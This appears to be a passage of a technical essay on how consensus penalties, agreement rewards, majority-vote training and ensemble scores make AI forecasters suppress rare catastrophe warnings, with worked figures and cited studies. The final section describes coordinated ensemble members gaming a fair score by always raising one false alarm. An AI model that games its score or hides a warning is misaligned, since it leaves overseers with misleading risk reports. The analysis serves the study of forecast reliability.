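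With enough outcomes, training on the Brier score can already correct a model's excessive warnings, and the penalty then corrects them a second time. Suppose 2% is the right probability in only a quarter of the cases where a model reports it. Training on the Brier score alone would lower its forecast in those cases to 0.65%, and adding a penalty with λ = 3 would lower it further, to 0.31%.

### When the consensus is recalculated

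The analysis so far assumes a fixed consensus. Developers might instead train a group of models in rounds, comparing each model's report with the average of the other models' latest reports. If each model reaches its best report in every round, the gap between the group's average report and its average belief is multiplied by λ/(1 + λ) each round. With λ = 3, about 90% of the gap closes in eight rounds.

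If all four models have found evidence of a 2% risk but start by reporting 0.2%, their reports rise to 0.65%, 0.99%, then 1.24%, and approach 2%. The penalty delays the warning but doesn't permanently weaken it, because the consensus rises with the reports.

If only one of the four models has found the evidence, the average report settles at the group's average belief, 0.65%. The overseer's pooled forecast is therefore the same as if all four had reported honestly, but the individual reports are harder to interpret. The model with the evidence ends up reporting 0.92%, and the other three report 0.56%, nearly three times the risk that their own evidence supports. An overseer who took those three reports as independent signs of danger would be misled. In a group of ten with one informed model, the average settles at 0.38%.

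Pooling forecasts after training the models against a fixed consensus dilutes the warning more. The informed model reports 0.65% and its three peers each report 0.2%, so an equally weighted pool gives 0.31%.

The reports stay apart because the outcomes keep moving each model's report toward its own evidence. In a classic model of agreement by the statistician Morris DeGroot, by contrast, people repeatedly replace their opinions with weighted averages of everyone's until all are the same. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (Carvalho and Larson, 2012) studies a version in which people give more weight to opinions near their own. Three experts who start at 90%, 5% and 20% all end at about 32%, below their initial average of 38%, because the expert at 90% has less influence. AI forecasters could converge in the same way if developers trained each new generation to treat the previous generation's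 reports as its evidence.

### Penalties for unfamiliar text

The usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning measures how far the trained model's distribution over text is from that of a reference model, normally the same model before this stage of training. Let π(o) be the probability that the trained model produces an output o, π₀(o) the probability that the reference model produces it, and R(o) its expected reward. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence of π from π₀.

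At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot help, so R(o) − β log(π(o)/π₀(o)) must be the same for every output. Rearranging this gives the formula derived in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026):

π*(o) ∝ π₀(o) exp(R(o)/β).

The penalty can therefore keep an output rare even when it is the best one. Suppose the reference model outputs 0.2% in 99 of 100 attempts and 2% in the other, and the evidence supports 2%. With β = 0.01 and a Brier reward, the optimal model outputs 2% in only 1.03% of attempts, because the expected reward for 2% is only 0.000324 higher than for 0.2%. With a log reward, the share is about 15%. Raising the share to half would require lowering β to about 0.00007 with the Brier reward or 0.006 with the log reward.

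*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every output some probability, the optimal model does too. But training can reinforce only the outputs it samples. If the reference model gives a 2% forecast once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will include that forecast.

The same penalty can also preserve unusual behaviour. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) shows that outputs with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the reference model. If investigating an unlikely danger receives the same reward as ignoring it, the penalty preserves the model's initial tendency to investigate.

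In experiments with a small language model reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), the penalty's effect depended heavily on the task and the reference. On PantryPlan, where the initial model already produced varied solutions, a penalty with β = 0.3 kept them varied, and the model solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. On a mathematical task, the model solved only 20.7% within eight attempts under the same penalty, compared with 81.6% under a method that replayed correct solutions found earlier in training.

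A penalty on text has a different effect from a penalty on disagreement with peers, because the reference model's probabilities depend on what the forecasting model has already read and written. Given a document that clearly supports a 2% risk, the reference model might readily write "2%" too, so the report itself would add little to the penalty. The unfamiliar searches that led to the document might add more. A penalty of λ(q − c)² applies to the conclusion, however good the evidence, and not to the search. The two penalties become similar if the reference model has learned to repeat the consensus.

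Developers of AI forecasters can also do without the penalty on text, as Ye and colleagues did by setting its coefficient to zero.

### Preference collapse

Much of the research on how KL penalties affect minority views concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict their preferences. They then train a language model to earn a high reward, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to a reference model.

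*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the reference can override raters' preferences even when the reward model is perfect. At β = 1, the trained model's odds of giving one response rather than another equal the reference's odds times the raters' odds. If 70% of raters prefer response A but the reference favours B by 99 to 1, the trained model chooses A only about 2% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which a minority preference almost vanishes, *preference collapse*, but a majority preference can almost vanish too, as in this example.

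Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of responses from two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference models often favoured one response almost completely, while the reward models' preferences were more even. After standard RLHF, the trained model's preferences diverged from the reward model's by 2.23 for Llama and 1.16 for OPT. A training method that rewards variety among plausible responses reduced the divergence to 1.57 and 0.68. With Llama, it also made the text less predictable and more than doubled its length.

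Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, describe a second effect, in which the optimal model raises the raters' preferences to the power 1/β, where β is the weight on the KL penalty. If 80% of raters prefer one response and 20% the other, β is 0.1, and the reference model favours neither, the trained model gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. The KL penalty controls both variety and closeness to the reference model, so they propose a separate setting for each. They also note that favouring the majority somewhat can help when raters disagree because of mistakes.

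Slocum and colleagues attribute this loss of variety to the KL penalty, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that it comes from maximising expected reward, which the penalty counteracts. The formula supports the second explanation for the 80–20 example, since a smaller β, which weakens the penalty, makes the imbalance worse. The bias that Xiao and colleagues found does come from the penalty, however, because the penalty brings in the reference model's preferences.

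Preference collapse applies only partly to probability forecasts. The 80% and 20% describe how often a model should give each response, whereas a forecaster's 2% is the response itself. A forecaster that writes "2%" every time never varies its answer but still expresses the right uncertainty. The collapse would matter if an overseer estimated the risk by repeatedly asking for a yes-or-no answer and counting the yeses. If raters preferred "no" 98% of the time, a model trained with β = 0.1 and a neutral reference would answer "yes" less than once in 10¹⁶ attempts.

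The reference's influence carries over to probabilities. A rare report stays rare if the reward for being right is small compared with β, as it usually is for catastrophes under the Brier score. Weakening the penalty by lowering β is also risky. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when a model can't represent the ideal mix of outputs, a small β pushes it toward a few outputs that reliably earn the reward. For a forecaster, those could be a few research routines that work on ordinary questions but miss unusual dangers.

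### Majorities among human raters

Aggregation can also remove information before training starts. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge AI responses to prompts about local issues such as religion, language and work. For each of 107 prompts, three people marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more raters. Training on only the most popular response would have discarded the others.

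The 79% is weaker evidence of hidden agreement than it may seem. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If each rating had been an independent random choice with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. The study shows that choosing a single winner discards many acceptable responses, but it did not include training a reward model, so it doesn't measure the effect on a language model. A lone warning is also a different case because it lacks majority support, so a rule that kept every response accepted by two of three raters would still discard it.

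Weighting raters by reliability is an alternative to a majority vote. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people who judged the movements of simulated robots, with most error rates between 15% and 40%. Its method estimated each person's reliability from patterns of agreement, without knowing the right answers. In most cases it trained better robots than a majority vote did, especially when reliability varied widely. It could also detect a minority that consistently disagreed with the rest. But the method assumes that most of the crowd judges by the correct standard. It would rate a forecaster who was alone in understanding a danger as unreliable, so an overseer would need outcomes or a review of the evidence to tell that forecaster from one who really was unreliable.

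### Forecasters with reputations

Human forecasters can face a similar penalty even if nobody designed one. Carvalho and Larson cite Friedman's 1983 suggestion that experts with a reputation to protect may forecast close to the likely consensus, while those trying to build one may overstate outcomes they expect the consensus to understate. This is a conjecture, not an experimental finding.

In the penalty, λ is positive for an expert protecting a reputation and negative for one building a reputation. With λ = −1/2, the best report in the running example is 3.8%, and knowing about the neglected risk is worth twice as much as under the Brier score alone. A newcomer might therefore search harder for such risks than an established expert would, but might also exaggerate them.

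This comparison also suggests that paying more for accuracy would reduce herding. If an expert's reputation is worth three times as much as the payment for accuracy, λ is 3 and the best report is 0.65%. Doubling the payment halves λ to 1.5 and raises the best report to 0.92%.

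## Rewarding agreement alone

The more heavily developers penalize departures from the consensus, the less the outcome counts toward the reward, and in the limit it drops out. Developers may also leave the outcome out from the start, because nobody can score a forecast about the year 2100 in time to train on it. Either way, the result is an agreement reward, which depends only on how well a model's report matches its peers' reports.

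With squared distance, the reward is −(q − c)², so the best report is c, regardless of the model's own estimate. In the running example, a model that has found the evidence for a 2% risk and one that did no research both do best by reporting 0.2%. Tail knowledge therefore has no value (V = 0), and the effort condition f × V > k fails however little effort the research takes.

### Evidence that peers may share

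A model usually has to report before it sees its peers' forecasts, so its best report is the average it expects from them. Evidence about a catastrophe therefore raises its expected reward if it helps predict what the peers will report. Suppose a model finds a document that supports a forecast of 2% and thinks each peer has a 50% chance of having found it. If peers with the document report 2% and the others report 0.2%, the expected average is 1.1%. Reporting 1.1% instead of 0.2% improves the expected reward by 0.000081, a quarter of the improvement from the same knowledge under the Brier score. If each peer has only a 10% chance of having found the document, the improvement is 1% of that under the Brier score.

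Even this value disappears once the peers reason in the same way. Peers with the document would also report 1.1%. That lowers the expected average to 0.65%, so they lower their reports again. If models without the document keep reporting 0.2%, each round of reasoning halves the distance to 0.2%, until every model reports 0.2% whether or not it has the document. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites a general version of this result by Waggoner and Chen, who showed that paying people to match each other's answers elicits common knowledge, meaning information that everyone has, that everyone knows everyone has, and so on.

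### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues nevertheless propose rewarding agreement on questions that nobody can resolve, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented. In *reciprocal scoring*, organisers divide accomplished forecasters into two independent teams and pay each forecaster more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. If forecasters all expect the other team to work hard and forecast well, their best prediction of its median should be their own best estimate of the truth.

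They illustrate the danger with a question about how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Anna, Bob and Charlie can each answer zero with almost no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize if all three answers match. If all three answer zero, none can gain by changing their answer, so this is an equilibrium. The same is true if all three answer 100 million or all three answer 500 million, so the prize doesn't favour the best-researched answer.

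Their remedy is to include a forecaster who always does the modelling. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna will do it whatever they do, and everyone expects serious modelling to lead to the same answer, only the 500 million equilibrium remains. The second assumption leaves out private evidence. If Anna's research found something that Bob's would not, Bob could not match her answer by doing his own.

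Karger and colleagues concede that a forecaster who has read an untranslated article in an uncommon language has a reason to ignore it if the other team probably hasn't seen it. They suggest large teams that share information freely. If each of the other team's 50 members has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams therefore help with moderately obscure evidence. But if each member has a 1% chance, the whole team misses the article about 60% of the time, and at 0.1%, about 95% of the time. Whoever finds it must also persuade teammates, because one person can't move the team's median far.

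The formal argument for honesty also depends on the forecasters having no shared starting belief. In the model, forecasters care about the truth with strength α and about the prize for agreement with strength π. The best report is a weighted average of what a forecaster believes and what they expect others to report, as with a partial penalty where λ = π/α. Honest reporting is still best in this model because each forecaster has one unbiased piece of evidence, which is the best guide both to the truth and to the others' reports.

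A shared base rate changes this. Suppose an honest forecaster would give equal weight to the base rate and to their own evidence. If π is three times α, the equilibrium weight on their own evidence drops from one half to one fifth, because each forecaster knows that the others have also seen the base rate. That weight approaches zero as α does. Forecasts of rare catastrophes usually start from a shared base rate, so the model's result offers them little protection.

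### Two studies of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, and another for the same prizes for closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win only by lottery. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for people paid for accuracy, −0.52 for people paid for agreement and −0.34 for the control group. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.40), and they spent similar amounts of time on the task.

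Participants also gave a range for each quantity, from their 5th to their 95th percentile. On a measure that covered the whole range, the people paid for agreement did slightly worse than those paid for accuracy (p = 0.03). The measure added up the squared distances between each percentile and the outcome, so it penalised a wide range even when the uncertainty was real. The agreement group's median forecasts spanned a wider range on eight of the ten questions and the same range on the other two, which alone could explain its worse score. The result is therefore not clear evidence that agreement rewards harm forecasts of extremes.

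The experiment is good evidence that rewarding agreement can motivate people to use information that everyone has. Each question came with a link to historical data, and participants could expect the superforecasters to know at least as much as they did. The superforecasters were also competing for accuracy prizes, so they had no reason to settle for low-effort answers. But the experiment didn't test what people do when they have information that the superforecasters lack, as a model does when it alone has seen a warning.

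For the other study, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of a dozen proven forecasters in summer 2020 and scored each person against the other team's median. The teams estimated how 13 policies and combinations of policies would affect COVID-19 deaths in the United States. They did not communicate with each other, yet their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 correlated at 0.83.

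Their agreement didn't make the forecasts accurate. The median forecast without new policies was 280,000 deaths in 2020, but the actual toll was about 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by late September of that year. The policy estimates are harder to check because nobody can observe the results of policies that governments didn't adopt. In a survey afterwards, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by about 15% on average.

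### Forecasts of existential risk

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed pairing every long-run question with a reciprocal one, which would give forecasters feedback within days instead of decades. They warned that agreement between teams "is no guarantee of truth" and might reflect shared misconceptions.

A tournament that year tried part of this plan. Experts and superforecasters estimated various risks to humanity and predicted one another's estimates, and some of the bonus money depended on those predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reported that the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. Participants who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

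Someone with a common view can predict other people's views well just by assuming that they agree. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. People with unusual views would make this mistake if they assumed that others agreed with them, however good or bad their evidence was. Skill at predicting opinions is therefore weak evidence about whether the lower estimates are more accurate or whether a lone warning is right.

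The questions resolved so far don't settle the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) analysed 38 of them and found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on long-run risk. One result illustrates how rewarding agreement could make forecasts less accurate. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. An expert rewarded only for matching the superforecasters would have maximised their reward by reporting 2.3%.

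### Majority votes as rewards

Developers can also reward a language model for agreeing with itself. In *test-time reinforcement learning*, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model trains on questions whose answers the developers don't know. The model answers each question many times, and the algorithm treats the most common answer as correct. Attempts that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.

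Rewarding agreement alone often works. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, trained seven models this way on mathematics and science tests, and average accuracy rose by 20.4 percentage points. Voting helps when a model's correct attempts agree and its mistakes scatter across many answers. But rewarding agreement has the same low-effort equilibrium as the pandemic example. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, point out that a model could earn the reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem.

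Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse what happens to the less common answers. In the simplest version of their model, an answer's reward is the probability that another attempt gives the same answer. Let s be the share of attempts that give some answer and m the share that give the most common one. Under natural policy gradient, an idealised form of reinforcement learning, their equations imply that

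d/dt log(s/m) = s − m.

An answer's log-odds against the leading answer therefore fall at a rate equal to the gap between their probabilities. For an answer with a 45% share against one with 55%, they fall slowly, at a rate of 0.10. Suppose a model asked what will happen next year describes a catastrophe in 2% of attempts and an ordinary year in the other 98%. The catastrophe's log-odds then fall at a rate of 0.96, and its share drops to 0.2% in about 2.4 units of training time and to 0.02% in about 2.3 more. Ordinary policy gradient also scales each answer's update by how often the answer occurs, which makes the initial decline about 25 times slower but doesn't reverse it.

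An actual vote penalizes the catastrophe more. The catastrophe appears in only about 28% of groups of 16 attempts, because 1 − 0.98¹⁶ = 0.28. In the other 72%, all the attempts agree and earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing. If the algorithm breaks ties at random, the catastrophe wins the vote in about one group in seven billion. So in almost every group that could change the model, attempts with the catastrophe earn 0 and attempts with an ordinary year earn 1.

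Standard GRPO amplifies the effect by dividing by the standard deviation. When one of 16 attempts disagrees with the rest, its advantage is −3.9, while each of the others gets +0.26.

### A bonus for rare answers

Developers can counter this collapse with *exploration*, meaning any training term that keeps a model's answers varied. Hwang and Hwang find that the only stable states are ones where a single answer dominates if exploration is weak, and ones where many answers are common if it is strong. At intermediate strengths, the result can depend on where the model started.

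One kind of exploration pulls all the answers toward equal shares. With ten possible answers, the regimes change at exploration strengths of 0.10 and about 0.28. If one answer already has more than half the attempts, only a strength above the upper boundary can stop it from dominating, and then all ten answers end up with 10% each. At a strength of 0.10, the leading answer settles at 90% and the other nine at about 1.1% each. In both cases, a catastrophe's final share depends on the strength of the exploration and the number of possible answers, not on the evidence.

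Another option is a bonus for answers that few attempts give. If N out of G attempts give an answer, each of them earns an extra −b log(N/G), where b sets the size of the bonus. Near collapse, a group with any disagreement usually has one dissenting attempt and G − 1 that agree. Each of the majority attempts earns 1 for agreeing, while the dissenter's bonus exceeds theirs by b log(G − 1). The bonus outweighs the reward for agreement only if

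b > 1/log(G − 1).

This threshold is 0.51 for groups of 8, 0.37 for groups of 16 and 0.24 for groups of 64. These values apply if developers add the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If they add it afterwards, the division enlarges the reward for agreement but not the bonus, and a model with varied answers needs a bonus two to three times as large to keep them varied.

Hwang and Hwang tested these predictions with a small language model on 128 math problems from MATH-500, chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. With groups of 8 and no bonus, training collapsed the model onto a single answer on 66% to 79% of the problems they counted, depending on the random seed. A bonus of 0.6, slightly above the threshold, cut that share to between 0% and 1.9%. Adding the same bonus after the division left the share at 62% to 77%.

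With the bonus, the model solved 71.0% of problems at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32), compared with 56.1% without it. But the accuracy of a single attempt (pass@1) was lower, at 36.5% with the bonus and 48.1% without it. Pass@1 was 35.4% before training, so the bonus removed most of the single-attempt accuracy gained from voting.

When a separate model chose the best of 32 attempts, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it, but 60.3% for the model before any of this training. The bonus limited how much voting narrowed the range of answers, but the training was still not worthwhile for someone who could check answers afterwards. An overseer with a good way to check rare warnings might do better not to train on agreement at all.

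Hwang and Hwang also prove that, in the simplified model, exploration that treats all answers alike preserves their order. It can keep a correct minority answer available but can't make it overtake a wrong majority, because the reward doesn't distinguish a rare correct answer from a rare wrong one.

### Rescuing a correct minority

Mehrish and Vascon try to make this distinction using the attempts themselves. Their method, CoRE, measures how similar the reasoning is among attempts that reach the same answer and how confident the model was while writing them. A smaller group of attempts can then beat a larger one if its attempts support each other strongly enough.

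Suppose 8 attempts give the correct answer and 24 give the same wrong one. If the model is equally confident in both groups, the correct group wins only if its reasoning is more than (24 − 1)/(8 − 1), or about 3.3, times as coherent as the wrong group's. If the model is more confident in the correct attempts, the required ratio is lower. At the confidence gap that Mehrish and Vascon measured, it is slightly below 1. CoRE raised accuracy by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for ordinary voting, with larger gains on some of the tests where attempts disagreed.

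A rare scenario is too small a minority for CoRE, which excludes answers that appear only once when a larger group of matching answers exists. In the experiments' groups of 64, a 2% scenario appears at most once about 63% of the time. If it appears twice and the other 62 attempts agree, its reasoning must be 61 times as coherent as theirs. The same confidence gap would lower the required ratio to about 18, but CoRE's coherence scale allows a ratio of at most ten.

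*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds information from outside the vote. It describes a group of 32 attempts in which 18 share a wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 give other wrong answers. Voting rewards the 18 and teaches the model to give the correct answer less often. In an audit of one training run, rewards for wrong answers made up 82% of the reward errors in the final stretch. Overall, about 94% of the rewards were still right, because scattered wrong answers correctly earned zero. High average accuracy can therefore hide cases in which voting reinforces a mistake.

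Shen and colleagues add a second model that checks answers. They train it on separate problems with known answers, giving extra weight to wrong majority answers and correct minority answers. During the main training, it checks the most common answer and, if it rejects that one, the second most common. If it accepts neither, no attempt earns a reward. On 92,160 attempts from one run, this reduced wrong rewards from 5,100 to 3,365. The resulting models were more accurate than those trained by ordinary voting in all nine settings they tried.

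The checker could help with a lone warning if it examined one, but it examines only the two most common answers. When ordinary outcomes take several forms, a rare catastrophe will seldom be among those two. Training the checker to recognise sound warnings would also require resolved cases in which a lone warning was right, and these are scarce for catastrophes.

### Rare answers and small probabilities

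Majority voting, like preference collapse, suppresses answers a model rarely gives more directly than it suppresses small probabilities the model states. If a model writes "2%" in most of its attempts, rewarding the majority answer makes it write "2%" more often, so it keeps reporting the risk even though training never checks its forecasts against outcomes.

The vote does remove a minority *forecast*. If 13 of 16 attempts give 0.2% and three give 2%, training moves the model toward 0.2%, or toward 2% if the proportions are reversed. Training therefore strengthens whichever estimate was more common at the start, so the model's initial tendency matters more than the evidence.

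The result also depends on how the algorithm decides whether two numbers match. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts each give a different estimate between 1% and 3%, and the other four all give 0.2%. A vote that requires exact matches selects 0.2%, although three-quarters of the attempts put the risk at least five times higher. A reward based on distance from the average would avoid this split vote, but it would give the maximum reward to any number on which all the attempts agreed.

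If a model stops giving rare answers, the probabilities it states for rare events might still fall indirectly. A model may estimate the risk of a financial collapse partly by generating ways one could happen. If training on other questions has stopped it from describing unlikely scenarios, it may generate fewer ways and report a lower risk. This is plausible, but the experiments with majority votes did not measure it.

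### Imitating generated forecasts

Developers can also train a model to imitate its own output or an ensemble's. When each generation of models learns from the previous one's output, rare outcomes can disappear, an effect researchers call *model collapse*.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each new model learns a scenario's frequency solely from 100 samples of the previous model's output. A scenario with a 2% share is missing from all 100 about 13% of the time, and one with a 0.2% share about 82% of the time. A missing scenario can't return, because it is absent from the samples used to train every later model. Sampling doesn't favour either direction, so a scenario that starts at 2% keeps that average share across many sequences of models. But in each sequence, it eventually either disappears, which has a 98% chance, or becomes the only output.

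Larger samples slow this process. With 1,000 samples, a scenario with a 2% share has almost no chance of disappearing in one generation. Keeping the original data prevents a permanent loss. If half of each model's training examples come from original data in which the scenario has a 2% share, the scenario keeps reappearing even after a generation that missed it.

What a model learns from an ensemble's forecasts depends on how developers combine them. For the ensemble with one forecast of 2% and three of 0.2%, a model that imitates individual forecasts chosen at random will learn to give 2% in about a quarter of its attempts. A model that imitates the linear pool will learn to forecast 0.65%, and one that imitates the median will learn to forecast 0.2%.

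If developers then replace all four members with copies of the model that forecasts 0.65%, later averages stay at 0.65%. But no member forecasts 2% anymore, and their agreement gives an overseer no reason to look for the document behind the original warning. Applying the correction in Bridgewater's system, which lowers 0.65% to 0.016%, in every generation would make the loss much worse. The second generation would put the risk at about one in 3.6 million.

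## Ensembles whose members are trained on a joint score

In the ensembles described so far, each member outputs a probability. In weather forecasting, each member usually outputs one scenario instead, such as the temperature everywhere on Thursday, and forecasters get probabilities by counting members. If one member in 50 shows a destructive storm, the forecast is 2%. A single scenario has no probability to score, so developers score the members together. Training on this joint score can remove rare events from every member, even when no member follows a consensus, because a small ensemble can't express a small probability.

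### How many members a rare event needs

Suppose an event has probability p and each of M members independently shows it with probability r. The pooled forecast is the fraction of members that show it. This fraction averages r, but it varies from one ensemble to the next with a variance of r(1 − r)/M. The expected Brier score is therefore

(r − p)² + r(1 − r)/M + p(1 − p).

The middle term is sampling noise, which a model can reduce by showing a rare event less often. The whole expression is lowest at

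r* = (p − 1/(2M))/(1 − 1/M),

or at zero when p is 1/(2M) or less. With ten members the cut-off is 5%, so no member should ever show the 2% catastrophe. With 50 members, each should show it about 1% of the time, half as often as it happens.

The last column of the table gives the value of knowing that the risk is 2% rather than 0.2%, compared with its value when a model states a probability directly.

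| Members | Cut-off, 1/(2M) | Best r for a 2% event | Value of tail knowledge kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 25 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 1% | 1.02% | 31% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.52% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 1.95% | 100% |

With 25 members or fewer, V is zero, so the effort condition f × V > k fails, as it does when developers reward only agreement. Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* gives comparable figures for a more common event. If the event's probability is 25%, the best r is 0% with two members, 17% with four and 21% with eight.

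Even if ten members could coordinate to avoid sampling noise, they could forecast only multiples of 10%, and the closest of these to 2% is zero. A forecast of 10% would add 0.0064 to the expected Brier score, compared with 0.0004 for a forecast of zero. Rounding to the nearest available forecast gives the same cut-off of 1/(2M).

Ferro's remedy is to subtract an estimate of the sampling noise. If i of the M members show the event, the adjusted score is

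(i/M − y)² − i(M − i)/(M²(M − 1)).

The subtracted term averages exactly r(1 − r)/M, so the expected score is again (r − p)² + p(1 − p), and the best r is p. Ferro calls a score *fair* if an ensemble of independent members scores best when its members come from the same distribution as the outcome. A fair score gives any ensemble of two or more members full credit for knowing the probabilities of rare outcomes.

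The adjustment removes the penalty for a false alarm from a single member. Suppose one of an ensemble's ten members shows a catastrophe. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the ordinary Brier score gives the ensemble a penalty of 0.01, and the fair score gives none. If it does happen, the fair score gives a penalty of 0.80, compared with 1 if no member had shown it. Ferro explains that an ensemble usually shows an unlikely event in one member or none, so any penalty for one member would favor models that leave the event out.

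A fair score is better than an ordinary one for training, because developers can train with a few members and later generate many more. But *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather model, deliberately uses the ordinary Brier score to grade the frequencies in an ensemble of a specific size. That makes sense if users will read those frequencies as probabilities, since a user who sees one catastrophe among ten scenarios will think the risk is 10%.

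### Scoring a whole distribution

Temperature and wind speed are quantities, not yes-or-no events. The usual score for them is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

Here F(x) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than x, y is the observed value, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if y is no higher than x and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. The same score can also be written as

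E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term penalizes distance from the outcome, and the second rewards spread. For an ensemble with members x₁ to x_M, the standard version is

(1/M) Σ |xⱼ − y| − (1/(2M²)) ΣΣ |xⱼ − xₖ|.

The double sum includes each member's distance from itself, which is always zero. With two members, these zeros make up half the terms, so the reward for spread is half as large as it should be. With M members, the reward is 1 − 1/M times its correct size, and a model trained on the standard version learns to make its members too similar.

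Ferro calculates the effect for outcomes that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best standard deviation for the ensemble is 0.38 with two members, 0.63 with four and 0.79 with eight. These figures imply that members would produce extreme values much too rarely. A member of the eight-member ensemble would fall in the top 2% of the true distribution only about 0.5% of the time. With four members, this would happen about 0.06% of the time, and with two, about once in 30 million.

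A model that isn't restricted to a normal distribution would score best by cutting off the tails completely. The CRPS adds up Brier scores across thresholds, so the result for yes-or-no events applies at each one. No member should therefore take a value from the most extreme 1/(2M) of the distribution at either end. Ferro cites a similar result by Bröcker for members whose positions the forecaster can choose, which puts the highest of ten members at the 95th percentile.

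The fair CRPS removes the bias by dividing the double sum by 2M(M − 1) instead of 2M², so the average distance between members excludes each member's distance to itself.

A different score can favor too much spread instead. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson, 2015) fits a normal distribution to the members and grades it with the log score. A few members can lie close together by chance, which makes the fitted distribution too narrow, and the log score penalizes that heavily. The ensemble that scores best therefore has too much spread. The paper also derives a correction for this. So the loss of rare events comes from the standard forms of the Brier score and the CRPS, not from small ensembles as such.

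### Almost-fair training

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) trains an AI model on a version of this score. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that produces different members from different random noise. To save computation, ECMWF trained it with four members at low resolution and only two at high resolution, but after training it can generate as many as forecasters want. With so few members in training, the standard CRPS would have suppressed extremes severely.

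The fair CRPS also has a weakness. If every member but one matches the observation exactly, the last member can take any value without changing the score. This again lets one member raise a false alarm without penalty, but when the forecast is of a quantity, it allows absurd values as well as reasonable warnings. The low numerical precision common in training makes exact matches more likely. Lang and colleagues therefore use an *almost fair* score, which is 95% fair CRPS and 5% standard CRPS.

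Keeping 5% of the sampling term has a small drawback for rare events. In the yes-or-no case, the probability below which the best model never shows an event falls from 1/(2M) to 1/(40M), where M is the number of members, but not to zero. With two members, the cut-off is 1.25%, and a 2% event would appear about 0.8% of the time. With four, the cut-off is about 0.6%, and a 2% event would appear about 1.4% of the time. These figures are calculated from the formula, and a real network may behave differently because it can't adjust each probability separately.

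In medium-range forecasts, AIFS-CRPS outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on most variables and lead times (how far ahead a forecast applies). Its members also kept realistic detail ten days ahead, whereas forecasts from an earlier version trained on squared error became blurred. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026) lists several newer global models that also train on the CRPS, and its baseline still uses the 95% mixture.

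### When members share information

Fair scores assume that each member is an independent draw given the starting conditions. Members that coordinate can exploit the fact that the fair Brier score doesn't penalize a false alarm from a single member. Suppose ten members always arrange for exactly one of them to show a catastrophe whose true probability is 2%. Their forecast is always 10%, five times too high, but their expected fair score is 0.016, which is better than the 0.0196 expected from ten independent members that each show the catastrophe 2% of the time. The ordinary Brier score does penalize the false alarm, and gives the coordinated ensemble a worse expected score than one that never shows the catastrophe.

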